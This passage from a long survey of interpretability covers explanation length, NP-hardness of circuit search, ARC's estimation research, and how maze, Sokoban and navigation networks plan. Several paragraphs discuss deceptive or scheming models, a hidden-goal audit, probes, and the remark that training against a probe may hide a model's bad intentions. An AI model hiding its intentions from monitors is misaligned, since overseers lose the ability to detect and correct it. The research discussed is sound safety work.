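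The maths experiments by Vergara-Browne and colleagues also show diminishing returns. Olmo3 32B reached 72.2% with a program of 4,358 bits and 78.4% with one of about 1.2 million, a gain of only six percentage points for roughly 275 times as many bits. Still longer programs brought no substantial improvement. This pattern might reflect the task, but it could also reflect the methods the researchers used to find short programs.

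The number of rules also depends on what counts as a separate rule. Someone could list a million products of whole numbers up to 1,000, but one method of multiplication gives them all. An undiscovered principle could similarly shorten the list for another task. The many rules for playing Go well all follow from the rules of the game and a few screens of training code. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero reached a superhuman level by playing against itself, without studying human games, so the game's rules and the code are enough in principle to recreate a strong player. But reading them doesn't explain why a particular move is good.

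Much knowledge about the world, by contrast, doesn't follow from anything shorter. Lillicrap and Kording give the example of balloons, which are made of rubber or foil, are often held by children and clowns, and are red in a famous song. A person recognises roughly 30,000 categories of objects and knows many such facts about each. Lillicrap and Kording therefore expect networks with broad, human-like abilities to be even harder to compress than networks that only play Go.

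An explanation for human readers can say that a network recognises balloons by their shape and string without listing everything people already know about balloons. The relevant measure is therefore conditional complexity, which is the complexity of the explanation given what the reader knows. Readers' knowledge helps only as far as the network relies on the same facts as people do. It helps less in Go, where a network may have learned patterns that even the best players don't know.

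Lillicrap and Kording conclude that researchers should concentrate on a network's design, goal and learning rule, which can be described briefly. Understanding these helps people build better networks. But someone who wants to know why a trained network produced a particular output still has to study what it learned.

### How much performance a short explanation can recover

A heavy tail makes a complete explanation impractical, but a partial one may still be useful. Rao describes the tradeoff with a curve that gives the length of the shortest explanation for each maximum error. Explanations can be shorter when people tolerate more error.

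For a language model, the error could be the rise in loss when someone predicts text from a written manual instead of running the model. Suppose the model has a loss of 2.0, which means it typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 13.5%. Suppose also that a patient reader with a one-megabyte manual can reach a loss of 2.6, or a probability of about 7.4%.

The manual would be far shorter than the model, but it would also predict text less well, so a fairer comparison is with the smallest network that has a loss of 2.6. If that network takes up 20 megabytes, words describe these patterns much more compactly than weights do. If it takes up only half a megabyte, the manual is twice the size of the network. The second result is quite possible, because networks may rely on patterns that are awkward to put into words.

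Nobody has written such a manual for a large model. The dictionary for GPT-4 and the weight decomposition described earlier come closest, but both have thousands or millions of parts and still fail to reproduce the improvements the models gained late in training.

### Harder tasks and less readable parts

A harder task may also make the individual units of a network harder to understand. The neurophysiologist David Robinson suggested this in 1992, in *Implications of neural networks for how we think about brain function*, using simple networks based on the system that controls eye movements. In his view, the units contain only "bits and scraps of signals", and explaining a real neural network cell by cell is futile.

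Robinson's examples were small networks for one kind of task, and later evidence is mixed. Nick Cammarata's preliminary audits suggest that neurons in larger language models have narrower and more recognisable meanings. This may reflect the size of the model rather than the difficulty of the task, since having more neurons may allow each one to do a more specific job. But if Cammarata is right, an explanation can get longer while its parts get easier to understand. People could understand each of a model's millions of neurons, and an explanation of the whole model would still be too long for anyone to read.

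### Reasons for optimism

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), compares the complexity of an explanation with the size of the model rather than the complexity of the task. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* starts from the hope that explaining one behaviour never takes more parameters than the model has. If so, explaining why GPT-3 tends to use "happy" and "smile" together would take at most 175 billion parameters, the number GPT-3 has. That is far too many for a person to read, but a computer could perhaps search for the explanation while training the model.

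Christiano argues that an explanation of what a program does can be longer than the program, even when people know the program completely. His example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. Each cell's next state depends on its eight neighbours, and the rules take perhaps 200 bits to write down. But explaining why two patterns tend to appear together might require describing a particular arrangement of 250 cells, which can take 250 bits.

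A related conjecture is that finding an explanation takes no more computation than finding and running the model, and Christiano still considers it plausible. An arrangement of cells can cause a strong pattern only if it appears often, so a search that uses as much computation as the simulation should also come across it. ARC had neither a strong argument for the conjecture nor a clear counterexample. Even if the conjecture is true, the resulting explanations might be usable only by computers, and he expects that finding ones people can understand will be considerably harder.

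The strong version of Ayonrinde and Jaburi's Principle of Explanatory Optimism is that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of a certain class of intelligence. The weak version is that they can understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi assume that people have plenty of time, good explanations and memory aids. The principle would be false if networks depended heavily on alien concepts, which matter to a network's behaviour but which nobody could ever explain to a person.

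Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that minds above a certain level can understand one another, much as a universal computer can imitate any other computer if it has enough time and memory. They give no arguments that the conjecture is true, and they leave it to others to define the class of intelligences it covers.

Even the strong version wouldn't make explanations short. People could understand every rule in the million-rule task, so the principle would hold, but they would still have to read the books. The weak version depends on what "most" means. If it means just over half the total value, about 750 rules are enough, and a rare behaviour with serious consequences could easily be among the other 999,250.

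Gauderis and colleagues turn the weak version into a testable working assumption. They propose a length measure that gives shorter descriptions to structure people are likely to find readable, such as networks with few connections or with parts nested inside larger parts. If a network's description becomes much shorter under this measure, it should also become easier to understand.

They also draw on a mathematical result from Danhofer and colleagues, that any function a computer can calculate efficiently can be built from small functions that each depend on only a few variables. The number of small functions grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of inputs. This suggests that each small function may be easy to understand, but there may be a great many of them. If their number grows as the square of the number of inputs, for example, there could be about a million for 1,000 inputs.

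Gauderis and colleagues conclude that the optimistic assumption fails for a network that can't be compressed under their measure. But in practice, researchers will know only that their own attempts at compression have failed, and there may be a short, readable description that nobody has found.

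## How hard it is to find an explanation that exists

A network may have a short explanation that nobody can find in a reasonable time. Sudoku is similar, since anyone can check a finished grid in a minute, but solving one can take all evening. Computational complexity theory formalizes this difference between checking and finding, and researchers have applied it to the search for circuits.

### What NP-hard means

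Complexity theorists call a method fast if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. A search through every possible set of neurons isn't fast, because each extra neuron doubles the number of sets. A hundred neurons have about 10³⁰ subsets, and a computer that tested a billion of them per second would need 40 trillion years.

How hard a problem is depends on whether it has a shortcut, not just on how many candidates there are. There are about 10¹⁵⁸ ways to order a hundred names, but a computer can sort them alphabetically with fewer than a thousand comparisons.

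NP is the class of problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would also give a fast method for everything in NP. Nobody has found a fast method for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe that none exists, though they have no proof. An NP-complete problem is one that is both NP-hard and in NP.

### Questions about circuits

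In *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering* (2024), Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham challenge the belief, which they call folklore in the cognitive sciences, that networks are easy to reverse engineer because researchers can observe and change everything inside them. They prove that even a basic search for a circuit is NP-hard. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025), they extend the analysis to many other searches. Both papers study multilayer perceptrons and treat each neuron as a separate part.

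Three of their queries are close to what researchers try to do in practice:

- **Sufficient circuit.** Given a network, an input and a number u, find at most u neurons that produce the network's output on that input without the help of any others.
- **Circuit ablation.** Given the same things, find at most u neurons whose removal changes the output.
- **Circuit patching.** Given an input y, a set of other inputs and a number k, find at most k neurons with the following property: copying their activations from the run on y into a run on any of the other inputs makes the network give its answer for y.

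These versions are local, meaning they concern only the inputs a researcher has chosen. A global version requires the same thing on every possible input. In the counting network for two switches, neuron A and the output neuron are a sufficient circuit when one switch is on, because B is then zero. With both switches on, the same two neurons output 2 instead of 0, so they aren't sufficient globally.

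| Query | Chosen inputs | Every possible input |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient circuit | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Circuit ablation | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Circuit patching | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Quasi-minimal sufficient circuit | Fast method exists | Unknown |
| Neurons that respond to a concept | Fast method exists | Unknown |

Most computer scientists believe that the class Σ₂ᵖ contains harder problems than NP. The difference here comes from how circuits are checked. A researcher can check a local sufficient circuit by running it once and comparing the outputs, but checking a global one by trial requires running it on every possible input. A network with a hundred on-off inputs has about 10³⁰ possible inputs. Adolfi and colleagues think this gap partly explains why circuits that pass tests on one set of data often fail on others.

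### Finding a circuit by finding friends

The proof that sufficient circuits are hard to find starts from a problem that computer scientists already know to be NP-hard: whether a group of people includes k who all know one another. Adolfi and colleagues convert any such question into a question about a four-layer network. It has one input neuron, one neuron for each person, one for each pair of people who know each other, and one output neuron. The weights can work like this:

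- The input neuron turns on every person's neuron.
- A pair's neuron turns on only if the neurons for both people are on.
- The output neuron turns on only if at least k(k − 1)/2 pair neurons are on, which is the number of pairs in a group of k.

Suppose there are five people, six pairs know each other, and k is 3. The network has 5 + 6 + 2 = 13 neurons, and its output is on. A circuit of at most eight neurons that also turns the output on needs the input neuron, the output neuron and at least three pair neurons, which leaves room for only three people. Three pairs among three people means they all know one another, so finding the circuit also finds the group. The same construction works for any k, so a fast way to find circuits would quickly solve the problem about acquaintances and every other problem in NP.

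The network in this proof is shallow, and the circuit is small whenever k is small. Restricting the search to shallow networks or small circuits therefore doesn't make it easy.

Accepting a circuit slightly larger than the smallest one doesn't help much either. For all three queries, Adolfi and colleagues show that, under standard assumptions, no fast method can guarantee an answer within a fixed number of neurons of the best one, or within whatever percentage the researcher chooses. They also rule out fast methods that are wrong in only a few cases or with only a small probability. Some weaker guarantees could still be possible, such as always finding a circuit at most twice the smallest size.

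### Easier questions

A quasi-minimal sufficient circuit reproduces the network's output on a chosen input and includes at least one neuron known to be necessary to the circuit. Its other neurons may be unnecessary. A researcher can find such a circuit by removing neurons one at a time until the output changes. The neurons left just before the change form the circuit, and the last one removed is the necessary neuron. For a network of 1,000 neurons, this takes at most 1,000 tests, provided that the output changes at some point.

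It is also easy to find neurons that respond to a concept, if responding means having an activation above a threshold for every example of the concept and below it for every counterexample. A researcher only has to record the activations and compare them. Testing for backups is manageable if there are few candidate neurons. Twenty neurons have about a million combinations, so a computer can test the removal of each one, however large the rest of the network is.

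Adolfi and colleagues use these results to explain why automatic searches for circuits have had mixed success. A well-known method by Conmy and colleagues removes one component at a time as long as the behaviour hardly changes, so it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. Because it is fast, it is unlikely to solve the NP-hard versions of the search problem, and it may return circuits with unnecessary parts.

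### What the worst case says about trained networks

If the standard assumptions are right, no fast method can answer the hard queries for every network, but this doesn't show that any particular trained network is hard. The network in the proof encodes a puzzle about acquaintances, and training may never produce anything like it. Engineers often solve large instances of satisfiability, another NP-complete problem, because software can exploit the structure of the instances they meet. Adolfi and colleagues suggest translating local circuit queries into satisfiability problems to use that software.

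They accept that trained networks might have helpful structure too, but think the evidence so far suggests otherwise, since existing searches often return conflicting or unfaithful circuits. This evidence is fairly weak, because a poor method can fail on an easy problem. Their queries are also stricter than those in most research, where a circuit usually needs to reproduce only part of the behaviour. But a circuit is only a list of neurons, and someone still has to work out what they compute.

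Deliberately disguised networks are a more serious worry. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* says most cryptographers believe any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no fast method can learn anything from its code beyond its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights were scrambled like this, reading them would be hopeless. ARC therefore wants to watch networks during training and record each structure as it forms.

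### Computations without a shortcut

The scientist Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if nobody can predict its result with much less work than the process itself takes. Doubling is reducible. The last digits of 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and so on repeat in the pattern 2, 4, 8, 6, so we can tell that 2 to the power of a million ends in 6 without doing a million multiplications. Wolfram's standard example of an irreducible process is Rule 30, which repeatedly updates a row of black and white cells based on each cell's colour and its two neighbours' colours. Nobody knows how to predict the colour of the middle cell after a million steps without working through them.

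Wolfram's *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning* connects machine learning and biological evolution to irreducibility. He thinks training selects processes because they work, whether or not anyone could summarise them. He expects that researchers will often be able to trace every step without finding an overall explanation, and that requiring networks to be understandable would make them less capable.

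Not every trained network is irreducible. The addition network has a shortcut, because `(a + b) % 113` gives the same answers with far less computation. Even when a network is irreducible, anyone can predict its answer to a single input by running it. Irreducibility matters when there are too many inputs to try, or when a model works on a long task and its outputs become its next inputs for thousands of steps.

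Even then, irreducibility may limit predictions of details more than averages. Nobody can predict where each molecule in a balloon will be in a minute, but the pressure is easy to predict. Wolfram's argument rests on simple models, and nobody has measured how much of a language model's computation is irreducible.

### Shorter proofs from better explanations

If understanding provides shortcuts, the size of the shortcut could measure understanding. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* by proving minimum levels of accuracy for 151 small transformers. Each had learned to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, and on average the networks were right 99.92% of the time. They give any number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one smaller, then copy what they attend to.

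Trying all 64⁴ inputs, about 16.8 million, proves a network's accuracy without any knowledge of this method, but someone who knows how the attention block combines numbers can skip most of them. For the input 12, 50, 20, 31, they only need to check inputs that keep 50 as the largest number and 31 as the last, and that contain at most one of the other two numbers. If the network gets all of these right, it must also get the original input right, because attention takes a weighted average, and an average can't be worse than the worst of the values that go into it.

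| Proof | Approximate operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 141 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the account of how attention depends on size | 2 million | 70.2% |

The guarantees get weaker because the researchers have to assume the worst about everything their explanation leaves out. Better understanding can recover some of the loss without making the proof longer. The third proof relies on knowing which parts of the network hardly vary, and without that knowledge it guarantees only 34.9%. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee also tended to be stronger for networks that matched the explanation more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using compact proofs to grade explanations found by any other method, because accurate and simple explanations score higher.

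The main obstacle is noise. Suppose a calculation contains 100 errors of 0.01, each as likely to be positive as negative. They typically add up to about 0.1, but a proof has to allow for a total of 1. When Gross and colleagues simplified three matrices separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, so the proof guaranteed nothing. They suspect that there is often no short, readable reason why small errors don't build up. The loose bounds that Yip and colleagues proved for modular addition suggest that this problem isn't limited to one task.

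### Estimating behaviour from the weights

One way round the problem is to estimate what usually happens instead of proving what must happen. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work on compact proofs, has centred its research on this approach. *Competing with sampling* contrasts the partial, human understanding that most researchers want with ARC's goal of "full, algorithmic understanding", in which an algorithm uses the explanation to estimate how a network behaves on average. To succeed, the algorithm has to be at least as accurate as running the network on random inputs, for the same amount of computation. ARC conjectures that such an algorithm always exists. *Low probability estimation*, a talk by ARC's Jacob Hilton, presents this conjecture as a possible formal definition of mechanistic interpretability.

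Suppose a network computes 3·ReLU(x₁) − 2·ReLU(x₂), where x₁ and x₂ are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The average of ReLU(x) over this distribution is 0.399, so the network's average output is 3 × 0.399 − 2 × 0.399 = 0.399. An estimate from running the network on 100 random inputs would typically be off by about 0.2.

In deeper networks, the activations no longer follow a bell curve, and they depend on one another. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, handle this with cumulants, a series of numbers that describe a distribution. The first gives the mean, the second gives the spread and how activations vary together, and later ones measure how far the distribution departs from a bell curve. Their algorithm calculates each layer's cumulants from those of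 the previous layer, without running the network on any input.

Wu and colleagues tested their method on random networks with 256 neurons per layer. With two hidden layers, the best versions had about a thousandth of the squared error of sampling, and with four, between a tenth and a hundredth. With eight, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling. The researchers also estimated the probability of rare outputs. Using about as much computation as 5,695 runs of the network, they got typical errors below 30% for events that happen about once in 570,000 inputs. Running the network 5,695 times would have only about a 1% chance of producing such an event. ARC is interested in the method because the behaviours that worry it most may be too rare to appear in tests.

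So far, however, the method has good guarantees only for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Training adds structure that breaks the algorithm's assumptions. ARC hopes to detect that structure during training and pass it to the algorithm as advice, but *A Mike's-Eye View* says that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to do this.

Even tiny trained networks are hard to explain. *AlgZoo*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights that have learned simple algorithmic tasks. According to a summary by 4o4 AI, the largest network that ARC thinks it more or less fully understands has 32 weights. ARC's standard is stricter than most, because its explanations have to support accurate estimates. But ARC argues that researchers probably need to find networks with a few hundred weights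 easy to understand before they can hope to understand one with billions.

### AI systems that write the explanations

Much of this work is slow because people do it by hand, and AI systems could take over a large part of it. They already label neurons and the directions in sparse autoencoders, and Nick Cammarata's audits relied on such systems. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders go further and translate a model's activations into ordinary text. One network, the verbaliser, describes the activations, and another tries to reconstruct them from the description. Training rewards both networks when the reconstruction is close to the original.

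A close reconstruction doesn't guarantee a true description. For example, the activations might represent a question about aspirin, while the verbaliser writes that a doctor is asking about aspirin. If the second network, which reconstructs the activations from the text, ignores the word "doctor", the reconstruction is just as good and training doesn't penalise the invented detail. Anthropic found made-up content in the explanations between 35 and 75% of the time. The tool also missed a behaviour that researchers had deliberately trained into a model, because they had applied the tool to an unsuitable layer.

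Critics objected in 2026 that tools like Anthropic's autoencoders are as opaque as the models they are supposed to explain. People can still trust a complicated tool if they can check its results. Biologists trust AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, because they can compare its predictions with measured shapes. Nobody has comparable measurements for checking a tool's claim that a model is hiding its intentions. Anthropic itself recommends the autoencoders mainly for suggesting hypotheses.

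Simple tools can mislead people too, so it may be more useful to ask whether a particular claim can be tested. If an AI system proposes a small circuit for one input, a researcher can verify it with a single run, even without understanding how the system found it. But there may be no feasible way to check a claim that a circuit is right on every input, or that a model never deceives anyone. AI labour therefore helps most with finding explanations that researchers can then check.

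### Full or partial understanding

Researchers disagree about whether fully understanding neural networks is still a sensible goal. Leo Gao, who worked on OpenAI's sparse models, defends the goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He argues that different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, so testing a model's behaviour may not reveal whether it is scheming. He compares such tests to debugging by printing a few values at a time, which can leave a programmer with several wrong assumptions that a proper debugger would expose at once. He also expects future AI systems to be very different from current ones, and argues that someone who knows why a safety method works has a better chance of noticing when it is about to stop working.

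Gao thinks the field can measure its progress without an exact definition of full understanding. Researchers can replace a model's activations with ones predicted from explanations of the model and see how much performance drops. By the strictest measures he knows, every existing method scores zero. He therefore wants the field to value rigour more and work towards a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model. He concedes that full understanding may be impossible.

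Neel Nanda once had similar hopes, partly because of his own work on modular addition. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that the ambitious vision "just hasn't worked out very well". Models have turned out to be too messy for anyone to explain them completely and thereby rule out deception. He doubts that any other method can guarantee the absence of deception either.

Nanda now prefers to use partial understanding where it helps. In one experiment, researchers at Anthropic gave a language model a hidden goal and asked several teams to find it. Most succeeded, and the fastest team used a sparse autoencoder. Nanda has also become enthusiastic about probes, which use so little compute that they can run every time someone uses a model. His team found that probes can detect harmful requests even when the user has tricked the model into complying, because the model still represents the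 request as harmful. He warns that few people have yet tried to fool probes in real use.

A commenter on Gao's post doubts that full understanding is possible even for one question at a time. To be certain of an answer, a researcher would have to show that nothing elsewhere in the model invalidates it, which requires knowing the whole model. Less certain answers are also hard to trust, because components such as GPT-2's backup heads can take over for others that a researcher removes.

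Current results support Nanda's doubts about guarantees. A guarantee that a model will never do something must hold for every possible input, and claims of that kind are the hardest to check. By ARC's standard, even trained networks with a few hundred weights are hard to understand fully. Gao's goal depends on trained networks being much easier to understand than the worst case, or on researchers finding affordable ways to train networks that are.

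Another commenter points out that partial methods also have a weakness. If developers train a model until a probe stops detecting bad intentions, the training may hide those intentions from the probe instead of removing them. Using the probe only to choose between training methods would slow this down, but wouldn't entirely remove the pressure towards hidden intentions.

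## What has been found inside networks that navigate and plan

Pathfinding has a short, well-known solution, so its task complexity is low. Networks that learn it are therefore a good test of whether a simple task leads to a readable network.

### Breadth-first search in nine lines

Breadth-first search finds a shortest route by counting steps outwards from the goal. This Python function does it for a grid, given the set of free squares:

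```
def distances(free, goal):
    steps = {goal: 0}
    queue = [goal]
    for x, y in queue:
        for s in (x+1,y), (x-1,y), (x,y+1), (x,y-1):
            if s in free and s not in steps:
                steps[s] = steps[x,y] + 1
                queue.append(s)
    return steps
```

The goal gets the number 0, its free neighbours get 1, their free neighbours get 2, and so on. Here is the result for a small grid with the goal at the top right, where # is a wall:

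```
7  #  1  0
6  #  2  #
5  4  3  4
```

An agent then only has to keep stepping to a neighbour with a lower number. From the top left it needs seven steps, although the goal is three squares away in a straight line. The function has fewer than 300 characters, or about 2,200 bits, and works for mazes of any size.

### A maze network with two goals

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to walk through mazes to a piece of cheese. A policy network turns what an agent observes into an action. This one has 3.5 million weights and 15 convolutional layers, each of which applies its own small set of weights at every position in a picture. Each layer's activations form grids called channels, and each position in a channel corresponds to a part of the maze.

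During training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five area at the top right. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top-right corner. Both behaviors had earned the same reward in training, so the reward couldn't determine which one the network would learn. Breadth-first search avoids this ambiguity because its user specifies the goal.

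The researchers looked at about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner forked. Three distances predicted the agent's choice with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would reach the cheese. One was the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, which affected the prediction even after the researchers controlled for the number of steps. The network's choice therefore depends on a distance that breadth-first search never uses.

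About halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels were most active where the cheese was. Mini and colleagues tested them by replacing the channels' activations with those from another maze. When the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, the agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes. When the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, the move still changed in 11%, so the channels also carry some other information that affects the agent.

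They could redirect the agent by changing only one of the 32,768 activations at this stage. The agent then often walked to the part of the maze that matched the edited position, as if the cheese were there. They also removed the cheese and calculated the average probability, per step, of moving directly to a chosen square. In small mazes it was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. At the higher rate, the chance of ten correct steps in a row is only about 3%, though the agent can also arrive after a detour. Moving the real cheese worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways to track the cheese.

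This explanation is short, but it covers little of the algorithm. The cheese channels correspond to the word `goal` in the Python program. The rest of the program works out a route, and Mini and colleagues didn't find the part of the network that does this.

### Plans in a Sokoban network

In Sokoban, an agent pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one bad push can make a level impossible to solve. Breadth-first search still works if it moves between arrangements of the whole board instead of between squares. This makes the program only a few lines longer, but an open board of 64 squares with four boxes has about 38 million arrangements. Sokoban is also PSPACE-complete, which makes it at least as hard as every problem in NP, so a fast method for large boards is unlikely to exist.

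In 2019, Guez and colleagues designed a network that plays Sokoban well without a built-in search procedure. It has three convolutional layers, which run three times before each move, and it keeps some activations from one move to the next. It learns only from rewards for solving levels and placing boxes, with a small penalty for every step, and it is not told what its moves will do.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network of this kind plans ahead. They trained probes to predict, for each square, whether the agent would next push a box off it and, if so, in which direction. Each probe received only the 32 activations at one square of one layer, yet it did far better than a probe that received the board. Together, the predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. Several routes grew at once, forwards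 from the boxes and backwards from the targets, which resembles bidirectional search. The routes became more accurate when the network had extra time before its first move.

To test whether the network used these plans, the researchers built levels with a short and a long route and edited the activations to favour the long one. Edits to the last layer succeeded 98.8% of the time for the agent's own route and 80.6% of the time for a box's route, compared with 27.8% and 4.1% for random edits of similar size.

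Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran similar tests on hard standard levels, using a network with 1.29 million weights. Their probe predicted at least 90% of box movements 50 steps in advance. They also explained why the agent sometimes walks in a circle at the start of a level, even though every step reduces its reward. While it circled, its plan grew by 2.03 squares per step, compared with 1.37 at similar times when it wasn't circling. When the researchers made it wait six steps before moving, about three quarters of the early circles disappeared. Unlike breadth-first search, which can run for as long as necessary before the first move, this network does a fixed amount of computation per move, so it has to keep moving to do more computation.

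### How the network extends a plan

The probes showed that the network had a plan, but not how it made one. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), the researchers worked out much of the mechanism from the weights. The network has 96 channels, 32 in each layer, and they found that 59 of them store routes directly. If a channel for pushing right is active at a square, the network plans to push a box right from there. It builds a plan roughly like this:

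1. **Start.** Weights that read the board activate route channels beside the boxes, the targets and the agent.
2. **Extend.** Small sets of weights copy each activation to the next square, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. Weaker weights copy it into channels for other directions, which lets the route turn.
3. **Stop.** Targets and obstacles add negative values that keep the route from running through them.
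4. **Backtrack.** A negative value at a dead end spreads back along the route, and another direction can take over.
5. **Choose.** Channels for different directions suppress one another at each square until the strongest wins.
6. **Act.** Other channels turn the box routes into a route for the agent, pick out its next move and send it to the output.

These steps have counterparts in breadth-first search.

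| Part of the search | Breadth-first search | Sokoban network |
|---|---|---|
| Progress so far | A number for each square reached | Activations in the route channels |
| Possible moves | Free neighbouring squares | Extension weights, with negative values at obstacles |
| What to explore next | The oldest square in the queue | Many route ends at once, straight on before turning |
| Final choice | The lowest number of steps | The strongest activation |

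The network usually takes the shorter of two routes because a shorter one connects sooner. To confirm this, the researchers started it with two partly finished routes, one of 13 squares and one of 7. It chose the longer route when each was missing two squares, but the shorter one when the longer was missing three and the shorter two. Breadth-first search also finds short routes by reaching them first, but it records their length, and the network's route channels show no sign of doing so.

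To test the backtracking step, researchers made the negative value at a dead end positive. The network then planned a route straight through the wall. In a wider test on 512 levels, the same kind of change prevented backtracking in 85% of cases for the channels that store distant moves, but only 49% for those that store near-future moves. The second group also uses negative values for other purposes, which may explain part of the difference.

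The mechanism also explains why the network fails on large boards. The earlier study had found that it solves zigzag levels of up to 15 by 15 squares but fails on larger ones, however many steps it runs for. It fails because activations fade as the network copies them from square to square. If each copy kept 80% of the value, only 11% would be left after ten squares. With weights 1.2 times as large, each copy would keep 96%, and 66% would be left. The researchers multiplied the relevant weights by 1.2, and the network solved zigzags of up to 25 by 25. Larger factors could make its plans chaotic. The Python program has no such limit, because it stores exact numbers.

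Erasing what the 59 route channels had stored from the previous step reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. The channels' labels are only approximate. Formulas based on the board and the agent's future moves had a correlation of 0.66 with the channels for box routes and about 0.5 with those for agent routes. Taufeeque and colleagues consider these correlations lower bounds, because such simple formulas can't describe rejected plans or activations that build up gradually.

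The researchers found no clear meaning for 21 channels. They also can't explain what determines when the network switches from one box to another, or why a slight change in an obstacle's shape sometimes changes the whole plan. Four other networks of the same design, trained from different random starting weights, had similar channels and extension weights, but the researchers don't know whether other designs would learn the same method.

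Whether this counts as search depends partly on how search is defined. The 2024 study concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't generate several plans and pick the one with the highest predicted value. The later study found that pieces of routes compete square by square. Both can be right, since a network can resolve local conflicts without scoring a complete plan.

The six steps above are about as long as the Python program, but rebuilding the network would also require the full list of channels, which takes several pages. Much of the extra length comes from the network's design. Each layer can move information only one square at a time, so many channels in several layers speed up planning. The network also needs separate channels for near and distant moves, because two boxes may have to cross the same square in different directions at different times.

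### Other networks, other methods

Networks with different designs can find paths in different ways. *Spectral Journey* (2025) studied transformers that learned to predict shortest paths between connected points. They choose each step by comparing distances between learned positions and moving towards the option that looks nearest. The paper also describes an earlier six-layer transformer, trained on branching trees, that instead repeats a similar operation in each layer. *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (2026) reviews work on transformers trained on mazes, whose attention heads follow the connections between neighbouring squares.

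In *From Pixels to BFS* (2026), large commercial models took another approach to mazes presented as pictures. They converted the picture into a grid of text and tried out paths in writing, which took thousands of tokens, and gave up when a path was too long for the space available. GPT-5.5 solved 96% of the mazes and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 79%. This evidence comes from what the models wrote rather than from their weights.

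### Maps without sight

The maze and Sokoban networks could see the whole board. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (2023), Wijmans, Savva and colleagues studied agents that sensed only their own movement. The agents had to reach a point given as distances in two directions. They had ordinary network layers and a memory, but no part designed for making maps.

The agents reached their goal about 95% of the time in places they had never been. They remembered roughly their last thousand steps, followed walls and took shortcuts. Their memories contained maps of their surroundings, and some of their neurons detected collisions. The maps were selective and depended on the task.

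Breadth-first search needs a map before it starts, so it isn't a fair comparison here. Roboticists have other short rules for robots that navigate only by touch. One is to head for the goal, follow the wall after a collision, and head for the goal again when the way is clear. This takes perhaps a dozen lines of code, including the lines that track the robot's position. Much of what the blind agents did looks like such a rule, but their shortcuts suggest that they also use the map. Finding a map in an agent's memory doesn't explain how the network updates it or uses it to choose a move, so the part that would correspond to those dozen lines is still unknown.

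### The dispute over grid cells

An agent can keep track of its position by adding up its own movements, which is called path integration. In code it takes two short lines:

`x = x + dx`

`y = y + dy`

Rats and other mammals have neurons, called grid cells, that seem suited to this job. Each fires at many places that form a regular triangular pattern across the floor. On a straight track, a cell with a spacing of 30 centimetres would fire at 0, 30, 60 and so on. It indicates the animal's position modulo 30, and cells with different spacings can together narrow down where the animal is. The addition network combined its circles in much the same way.

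In 2018, Banino and colleagues at DeepMind trained a network to do path integration and found units that resembled grid cells. *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks* (2018) reported similar patterns. These results suggested that grids are a natural solution, since they had appeared in both brains and trained networks.

Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete disputed this in 2022, arguing that the grids depend on the experimenters' choices as well as the task. One such choice is whether the network reports its position as two coordinates or through simulated neurons that each respond to one location. If grids appear only with certain choices, a network can learn path integration without them, and the experimenters may have partly built in the structure they later found.

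It is also unclear whether the network uses its grids. *The Principle of Isomorphism* (2025) cites a 2023 paper by Lepperød and colleagues that attributes path integration in virtual agents to a different type of cell. *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (2026), a review of theories about why grid cells exist, cites work on grid cells that form without path integration. A regular pattern is therefore weak evidence of how a network tracks its position, unless removing the pattern disrupts that tracking. Even if the network does use its grids, an explanation with several spacings, directions and offsets is much longer than two additions.

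### Robots that follow instructions

Vision-language-action models (VLAs) take camera images and an instruction in words and produce a robot's movements. Most start from a model trained on images and text, and some add a second network, called the action expert, which generates the movements.

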